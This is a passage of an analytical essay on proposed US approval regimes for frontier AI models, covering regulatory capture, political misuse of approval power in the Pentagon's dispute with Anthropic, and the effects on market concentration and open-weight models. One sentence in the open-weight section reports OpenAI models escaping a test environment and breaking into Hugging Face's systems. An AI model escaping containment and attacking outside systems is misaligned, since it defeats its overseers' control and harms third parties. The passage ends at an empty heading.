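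Companies might lobby to raise or lower the threshold that determines which models count as advanced. One of Wei's interviewees said that industry tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would qualify. A company whose models already exceed the threshold might prefer a lower one that also covered its smaller rivals. Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks, which suits a changing technology but gives companies many more chances to argue over the definition. Outsiders can't check how much the laboratories influenced the secret American threshold of 2026, but the companies that saw a preview of the framework had a chance to comment that most open-source developers lacked.

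Control of the tests may matter more than control of the threshold. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the OpenAI blueprint of the same name, concentrates on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure RSI. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements with frontier developers, academics and security agencies, partly from data that the developers supply. Khan warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". Under this proposal, a law that treats all companies alike would depend on a measure that a few of them had helped to write.

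Hassabis recognised part of this problem. His standards body would first develop its tests in consultation with the leading laboratories and later build secret tests of its own. His stated reason was overfitting, since developers might train models to do well on a known test without making them safer. The laboratories' early role could still have lasting effects. If those that help to write the first tests all run their models on their own servers, they may treat monitoring of users as a normal safeguard. An open-weight developer can't monitor people who run its model at home, so it could fail a test that nobody designed to exclude it. The industry has to take part because much of the expertise is inside the laboratories. Khan would let the companies contribute, while the public body publishes its methods, has them checked independently and makes the final decisions.

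*Computers and staff* create a more direct dependence. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised during the Fable dispute could improve the government's testing, but an evaluator that relies on a company's computers will find it harder to surprise that company. Khan estimates from a draft House bill that CAISI might receive about $100 million a year. She expects the money to fall short for experts and secure facilities sooner than for computing power, because running tests is much cheaper than training a model.

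OpenAI's blueprint would bring AI researchers into government for temporary "tours of duty". Khan thinks a revolving door between AI laboratories and CAISI is almost unavoidable because so few people elsewhere have the skills, and notes that the blueprint includes no cooling-off periods or conflict-of-interest rules. Moves from government to AI developers can be just as problematic. For example, Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral.

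*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months without giving a reason. Excluding former AI lab staff reduces one conflict of interest but leaves fewer people who understand the models. This can increase information capture, because officials who can't check a developer's claims have to take them on trust.

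Whoever pays for the approval body also gains influence, and FINRA's record isn't encouraging. Kahn reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Labelling none is hard to defend, though the figure of 13 is open to argument because SLCG's clients may benefit from such findings.

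FINRA has also asked its federal supervisor to allow an industry majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The current requirement for a public majority dates from a case against FINRA's predecessor. If that account is right, even a safeguard adopted after a scandal can be challenged 30 years later. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

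*Removal* from the list depends on who knows that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's framework gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so the developer would often be the main source of evidence against its own model. It would also have the strongest reason to call a failure minor or already fixed. Rivals have the opposite incentive, and a system that acts on outside reports gives them a reason to search each other's products for faults. The order against Fable followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which also develops models, and shows how quickly such a report can lead to removal.

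OpenAI's deadline rule gives developers another way to benefit from a weak approval body, without having to persuade it. If CAISI is too overloaded to meet the deadline, the developer can release the model. Khan observes that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. A developer that wanted less scrutiny could submit enormous files or lobby for a small CAISI budget. But removing the deadline would let a regulator hold up Heron indefinitely. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

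### Interviews, news reports and campaign money

Wei and colleagues held 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024, well before these proposals. They spoke mostly with Americans in universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, as a channel of industry influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in ten, and control over the information officials receive in nine. The industry's high status and its influence on the media came up in seven each. The interviewers had shown the experts a list of possible channels beforehand, which may have prompted some answers, and the counts don't measure how well each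 channel works.

Most of these experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. When they worried about capture, they mostly expected weak rules or none, the reverse of the strict barriers in Stigler's classic case. The timing may partly explain this, since a federal power to block models was a remote prospect in early 2024.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms that can enable capture. They tried the list on 25 news articles, then applied it to another 75 from Reuters, and found 249 instances across all 100. The most common were influencing public debate and knowledge, and avoiding existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

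The study is a useful catalog of tactics, but by its own account it doesn't measure how much capture has occurred. Some of its categories are also much broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss understand it. For example, a company that takes an aggressive view of copyright law may be breaking the law without influencing any regulator. Relying on news coverage also biases the sample, because the press reports lawsuits and speeches but usually not private meetings about test protocols.

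One of Birhane's background examples comes closer to meeting the standard. Industry took part in drafting the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, and successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. Many people would consider this outcome worse for the public, and companies had reason to like it. The case still needs evidence that the companies' efforts caused the change, since governments worried about competitiveness might have wanted it anyway.

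The AI industry's political spending is easier to measure than its effects. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. Birhane and colleagues also describe tens of millions of dollars in pledges from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. That money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, and is meant to promote "industry-friendly policies".

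Anthropic, meanwhile, said it intended to put "substantial financial backing" behind its own policy proposals, which include mandatory testing. The industry is therefore paying for both lighter and stricter rules. Some of this spending may cancel out, but nearly all of it comes from people who build AI or invest in it.

### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, eliminating start-ups and open-source competitors. In August 2026 he called the agency that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario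 Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) records the dispute.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. The record supports him on this. Anthropic asked that its proposed federal transparency rules cover only established frontier developers, and its 2026 framework has the revenue and spending thresholds described above.

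Kahn mostly sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison is weak because a restaurant needs far less money than a frontier AI laboratory, and health inspectors already know what to look for.

Sacks's charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Anthropic is clearly trying to influence policy, but Congress has not created the agency, so there is no rule or decision to compare with the public interest. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for strict rules. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market two days after Amodei's essay appeared, which suggests that Anthropic had little control over its regulator.

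In July, Sacks said that Hassabis's plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. But a body that depends on the laboratories for funding seems easier for them to capture than a public agency, so someone worried mainly about capture would have reason to prefer Amodei's version. Perhaps Sacks was more concerned about the power of the state. Wei and colleagues advise some suspicion of capture accusations that serve the accuser's interests, and investors in lightly regulated start-ups have interests at stake, as Anthropic does.

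Amodei's reply is good evidence about which companies the rules would cover at first, but it doesn't rule out capture. Companies could still influence the yearly review of the thresholds, the choice of evaluators and the standard for passing. Most of the exempt companies also don't threaten Anthropic, because a start-up that became a serious competitor at the frontier would probably soon spend enough to lose its exemption.

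Other parts of Anthropic's framework support Amodei's case better than the exemptions do. A company that hoped to control the agency would not want random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases or equal treatment of models with equal capabilities, and the framework proposes both. However, a company can easily make promises in a policy paper and drop them when a bill is under negotiation. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would let the government block a model only over an *imminent* threat of very large harm, which appears to be a higher bar than the "significant risk" in its June framework. That change looks more like the weak rules that Wei's interviewees feared than the strict ones that Sacks attacks, although it could also be a compromise to win votes.

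Stronger evidence for either side would have to come from inside the process. For example, a dated draft might show that officials changed a threshold or a test at Anthropic's request and against the advice of their own experts. Outsiders cannot look for such a draft while the American framework remains secret.

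## How could officials misuse the whitelist?

An official could use the power to approve a model as political leverage over its developer, whereas in regulatory capture companies influence officials. The official might delay a model because its developer criticised the government, let an ally release first, or approve only models that give politically welcome answers. A developer could therefore be delayed or refused approval despite an excellent safety record.

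The two problems can occur together, because a company that wants favours may gladly offer something in return. But reducing one can worsen the other. Having political appointees make the decisions instead of industry experts would probably reduce capture, while making it easier for a vindictive president to punish a company.

The best-documented American case concerned which models the government buys, rather than which models companies may release. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic sued, and many of the emails and memos behind the decision became public through the lawsuit.

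### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

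On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

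Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, his post would have barred military contractors from buying access to Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

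The formal label, dated 3 March, was narrower. It relied on two procurement laws and excluded Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, allowing up to 180 days to remove them. Anthropic could still sell to everyone else. It estimated that the measures would together cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but a court suspended most of them on 26 March, so nobody can check that figure.

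### Opposite results in two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

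Lin concluded that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern until the argument became public. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, a claim the government later dropped because Anthropic can't access or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

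On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns an *adversary* who might sabotage or subvert a system, but this one covers *any person* who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. The majority read both words broadly. "Manipulate" could mean simply to control skilfully, and "deny" could mean to decline to allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association. On that reading, the company's motives are irrelevant. The judges added that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

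Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, and she warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings are compatible on the two statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of hers, but they conflict over motive. The D.C. majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Government lawyers argued similarly in California, noting that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years before anyone took action against it. Both explanations have some support, and they may fit different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it doesn't explain very well why the federal housing finance regulator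 also had to stop using it.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the surviving label lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

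### A security risk that agencies still wanted

On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic announced its Mythos model. According to press reports that Lin cited, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began deploying it, and the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies use it. About two months after the designation, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and adopt new Anthropic models (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*).

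Some of this has an innocent explanation. The Pentagon had allowed itself months to phase Claude out, Lin's injunction had suspended the wider ban, and an agency may sometimes need a product that it considers risky. But officials who seriously feared that Anthropic would poison its software would probably not have wanted its newest model at the NSA, so the label looks at least partly like a bargaining tool.

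An approval body would have a stronger way to punish developers. The label threatened Anthropic's government business, but refusing to list a model would shut its developer out of the entire market. Hegseth also had to sign a determination that judges could later examine, whereas an approval body could punish a developer without refusing anything, by asking for another round of tests.

### Approval that depends on what a model says

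Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral. The order's main example of a forbidden dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

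Under guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025, vendors must normally give an agency an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how they built and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. An agency that wants more can ask about later training, the model's standing instructions, tests for political bias, and changes made by resellers. Vendors generally don't have to hand over the model's parameters. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

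On paper, the order is mostly a disclosure rule, and it is far milder than China's filing system, which sets pass marks for models' answers to political questions. The government also has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what private citizens may read. But the word "neutral" is open to misuse, because there is no agreed test for it and the order singles out ideas associated with one side of American politics. An official who disliked an answer about affirmative action could call it dogma. The vendor might then retrain the model to avoid a dispute, which would also change the answers the public gets if the vendor sells them the same model.

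The left-leaning Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release, though it gives no example of this happening. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

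### Pressure that never becomes an order

Courts usually review actions that officials have taken, such as refusing a licence. Informal pressure can escape review because the company gives in before there is anything to challenge.

Suppose an official hints that an imaginary model, Heron, will be approved more easily if its makers withdraw a report criticising the government. Withdrawing it would cost them $10 million in lost goodwill. They think refusing carries a one-in-four chance of a four-month delay costing $80 million, an expected cost of $20 million, so they withdraw the report. The official never has to delay Heron and may never have intended to, and the file shows only a normal approval.

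Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the White House benefits from the June 2026 order being voluntary. Courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute, but they have much less to block when companies cooperate. OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of GPT-5.6 may be an example of such cooperation.

Courts can review informal pressure by officials. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a state regulator could not pressure insurers into cutting ties with a group because of its views. Lin relied on that decision, and she treated Hegseth's social-media post about contractors as a reviewable order even though the government conceded that he had no authority to issue it. But someone still has to sue, and Anthropic had reason to because it had already refused to comply and had a great deal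 to lose. A developer that complied would have less reason to sue, since it would need the same officials to approve its next model and would have to tell its customers what it had given up.

Just Security adds that large developers may not feel coerced. Being close to the White House can help them keep out competitors, which gives them even less reason to complain. The article notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming "trusted partners".

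### One party gets the model first

The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. The Republicans would get the newest model early, and the public might never find out.

The June order wouldn't clearly prevent this, because it doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long early access may last. Officials could also give a respectable reason for the arrangement, since hackers frequently target political parties and the programme is meant to help defenders. If the Democrats found out, they could argue that the government had discriminated against them because of their politics. The government could reply that the developer chose its own partners. To rebut this, the Democrats would need evidence of what officials had told the developer, and an informal arrangement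 tends not to produce such evidence.

The example requires a cooperative developer, and a large company would risk its reputation if an employee leaked the story. The benefit might also be modest, since the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days and a campaign could do most of the same work with a slightly older model. A lead of several months in finding voters or weaknesses in an opponent's software would be more serious. The hypothetical is therefore better evidence of a gap in the rules than of a likely plot. In the think tank's other example, a president holds back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. That seems more likely to merit concern in ordinary years.

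### The government's case for discretion

Officials sometimes have good reasons to act quickly and explain little. If testers found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, publishing the details might teach others how to do it. Waiting for a hearing could leave the model available when the danger is greatest. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

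There is also a democratic argument that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military uses. He filed a brief on the government's side.

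The democratic argument is strong, but it mainly supports finding another supplier, which Lin's ruling allowed, and doesn't justify punishing the old one. The government could not rely much on secrecy or urgency in her court, because it filed its entire record publicly and offered no evidence of an emergency. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to accept that the Pentagon had needed to move fast.

### How to tell security from retaliation

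A sound security decision should start with evidence about the model, but in Anthropic's case the threat came first. Hegseth threatened the label on 24 February and announced it on 27 February. Michael finished his analysis on 2 March, one business day after the announcement. A technical finding, or an assessment made before the dispute by someone outside the negotiations, would have been much more convincing. The Pentagon said it was auditing Anthropic's software for malicious changes, but in court it did not claim to have found any.

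The restriction should also be about as broad as the danger. The law in Lin's case required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his letters didn't discuss any. Officials may have chosen the punishment before the reason if their reasons change under questioning, as the government's did when it first cited mid-operation shutdowns and then poisoned updates.

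Officials cannot easily fake equal treatment. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic depended on trust. OpenAI is the closest comparison because it announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater." If OpenAI's contract prevents the same two uses, the Pentagon will struggle to explain why only Anthropic's restrictions posed a security risk. If the contract allows every lawful use, the Pentagon's claim that the dispute was about a contract term becomes more believable.

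## How would required approval change the number of developers?

Even an approval body that resisted pressure from companies and politicians would change the market, because approval takes money and time, and some developers can spare far more of both than others.

### A market with few sellers

Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic took 31.4% of the world's revenue from large language models, OpenAI 29.0% and Google 12.1%. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms give an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Counterpoint's revenue shares give about 2,075, and the US Justice Department's merger *Guideline 1* classifies markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

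The answer changes a good deal with the measure:

| Measure | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Anthropic 31.4%, OpenAI 29.0%, Google 12.1% | About 2,075 |
| Monthly users, first quarter of 2026 | Meta 25%, OpenAI 22%, Google 18% | About 1,600 |
| Visits to seven chatbot websites, October 2026 | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | Just under 4,000 |

The website figures come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). They leave out phone apps and most business use, so they probably overstate ChatGPT's lead. The user figures understate its lead because they count someone three times if that person uses three chatbots.

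Revenue is the best guide to who could afford an approval process. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that by August OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year. Every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion, according to the latest figures available to them. The two leaders' figures aren't strictly comparable, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its cut, but accounting differences can't explain a gap that large. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

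*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains why the market might become concentrated. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs very little. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with a million customers has to recover $1,000. Data, specialised chips and skilled staff are also scarce. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) adds that a company that already owns a popular cloud service or office program can put its own model in front of customers.

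The market has few large sellers, but customers have been quite willing to switch between them. ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic fell from 77.6% to 53.7% in a year, while Gemini's rose from 7.3% to 26.7%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*.

### When a developer would give up

A developer has reason to build a model that needs approval if

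M > A + D

M is the developer's expected margin on the model, after training and running costs, if sales could begin at once. A is the cost of approval, including tests, staff and lawyers. D is the revenue lost to delay.

Delay is expensive because frontier models lose commercial value quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, noted in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Suppose an incumbent's model would earn $600 million at a steady rate over six months and almost nothing afterwards. A 30-day review would cost the developer one month of those earnings, or $100 million. If the same $600 million instead came in at a rate that started high and fell steadily to zero over the six months, losing the first month would cost about $183 million.

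Both figures apply only if competitors don't wait too. If every developer spends 30 days in review, rival models also arrive 30 days late, so a developer postpones most of its sales instead of losing them. A uniform delay is therefore much less damaging than one that is longer for some companies or that foreign competitors avoid.

Suppose a start-up also has a model that would bring in $30 million in revenue over the same six months. Both companies expect to keep 40% of revenue as margin, sales are steady, and approval costs $10 million, an invented figure. The calculation leaves out any running costs that the delay saves.

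| $ million | Incumbent | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue without approval | 600 | 30 |
| Margin (M) | 240 | 12 |
| Cost of approval (A) | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue lost to a 30-day delay (D) | 100 | 5 |
| Margin left | 130 | −3 |

The delay costs each company a sixth of its revenue, while the fee costs the start-up a third of its revenue and the incumbent under 2%. The start-up could have survived either the fee or the delay alone, but it gives up when faced with both. An incumbent with ten models can also spread some of its approval costs across them, because the same lawyers and testers can work on each application.

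The risk of refusal makes this worse, because the company has to train the model before it gets the final decision, and a refusal wastes most of the money already spent. For the start-up, a one-in-five chance of refusal would remove $6 million of expected revenue, half its margin, even if the review were free and instant. Investors can't estimate that chance without a published standard, and in June 2026 there wasn't one.

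### From seven developers to three

To see what such exits could do to concentration, imagine seven developers with market shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The index is

30² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² + 5² + 5² = 2,100

If approval becomes compulsory, the four smallest developers might leave. If their customers then divide among the other three in proportion to size, the remaining shares are 40%, 33.3% and 26.7%, and the index rises to about 3,420. Any other division would still leave the index at 3,333 or higher, since that is the minimum for three firms. Even if the developer with 10% stays and only the three smallest leave, the index reaches about 2,800.

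Under the American guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800, though the companies can try to rebut that presumption. Here the index rises by about 1,320 points. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed that the guidelines are still in force, but they apply to mergers. No law requires Congress to run the same test before it passes a statute that would drive four companies out of a market.

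The index is an imperfect warning because it doesn't measure whether a new developer could enter next year, and the possibility of entry may restrain prices even in a market with three firms. Required approval would weaken that restraint too, since a new developer would face the same fee and the same wait.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Nobody has measured how required approval affects the number of frontier developers. The closest well-studied case of a new compliance cost in software is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

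*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The drop in new apps is more worrying for AI, because an app that leaves may have had few users, but nobody can tell which of the unmade apps would have become popular.

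*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR, the sites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised concentration among suppliers by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

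In that study, customers rather than the regulator dropped the small suppliers, perhaps because a well-known supplier seemed safer when nobody was sure how officials would apply the law. A whitelist could have a similar effect among approved models. A bank might choose an incumbent's model over Heron, the start-up model imagined earlier, even if both were on the list, because it expects the incumbent to keep its approval.

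The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR also has no general requirement for approval before launch, and making an app costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. These studies are good evidence that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and newcomers, but a poor basis for predicting that a third of AI developers would leave.

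### Models that nobody can recall

An approval body can attach conditions to a closed model because its developer still runs it, but no single owner controls the copies of an open-weight model once it is released.

Conditional approval therefore doesn't work for open-weight models. Suppose the board decides that Heron is safe enough as long as its makers monitor users. If Heron is closed, the board can approve it on that condition. If it is open-weight, the board has to either refuse it or accept the risk without monitoring, even though the model is the same.

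Open-weight developers would also struggle to meet the entry condition, since many earn little directly from their models. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, had 140 million monthly users in early 2026, but Counterpoint estimates that it earned only about $41 million that quarter, or 0.2% of worldwide revenue. Patience (2026) observed in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model it published in October. Meta can pay for approval from its advertising income. Universities usually have no such income, and neither do volunteers who retrain published models and may then need approval for the new versions.

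These models have little revenue and almost no weight in the HHI, but losing them would hurt competition more than that suggests. Patience argues that they limit what other developers can charge even without a large market share, because customers can switch to a nearly free model if a closed one becomes too expensive.

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a developer can't withdraw one or update its safeguards. David Sacks and other critics saw a risk of regulatory capture. The headline was stronger than OpenAI's position, since its spokesperson said China's progress was "not an argument against openness"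 and asked for a national system that could evaluate new models quickly.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions. The original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI signed almost at once, and Google had signed by 26 July, when the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) counted 50 signatories, not including Amazon or Anthropic. A week later there were 235, including Amazon (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called Anthropic the industry's clearest public sceptic.

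The letter's signatories concede much of Amodei's argument. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarised the letter as saying that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that open models reduce dependence on a single supplier, and that closed models aren't automatically safe. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that become more useful when good models are free.

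That month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Both sides could cite the incident. The models were closed, so keeping their weights secret had not prevented the attack. But OpenAI could stop running them, whereas nobody could recall an open-weight model with the same abilities.

An approval body could exempt open-weight models that stay well behind the frontier. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among such models in any case. But a model may remain dangerous after the frontier has moved past it. If it can help attack a power grid, it can still do so a year later, when better models exist.

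### A head start for selected customers

Approval can also give some businesses that use AI an advantage over others, if they get a model first. The clearest antitrust criticism of early access concerns Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began as a private arrangement before the government restricted Mythos. More than 40 companies initially joined. They could use an early version of Mythos only to find and fix security flaws, and they shared what they learned.

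Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that this risked violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Google, a member, could use Mythos to secure its browser before many of its smaller rivals could secure their products. The large security company CrowdStrike was also a member, but smaller security firms were not. Once Mythos or a similar model became widely available, nonmembers' products would be easier to attack. Singh also worried that regularly exchanging technical information could lead members to align their business decisions, or that their shared practices could become an industry standard that newcomers would struggle to meet.

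The concern about competition seems stronger than the legal case. An American seller can generally choose its own customers, so a court would probably want evidence that the members had agreed among themselves to keep others out. Singh identifies the risk of such an agreement but doesn't show that there was one. Beginning with the most widely used software also makes good sense for security. But the members gained a head start even if everyone acted in good faith. A few weeks might not matter much, but a year could decide which security company wins a contract.

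Singh proposes a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge their plan. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. For Glasswing, a review could have examined how long exclusive access would last and which information members could exchange. General guidance would also help, but the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The Justice Department was still seeking comments on a replacement in 2026.

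Antitrust law mainly covers private agreements, so it would probably help less if the approval body chose the early customers. The approval statute would then need its own limits on early access.

Restricted access also affects which developers survive. Ball pointed out that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred or so companies on a government list. A developer with a profitable search engine or cloud business can wait for permission to sell more widely, but a company that only sells models may have to raise money or find a buyer while it waits. The most likely buyers are incumbents.

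### Would exempting small firms solve the problem?

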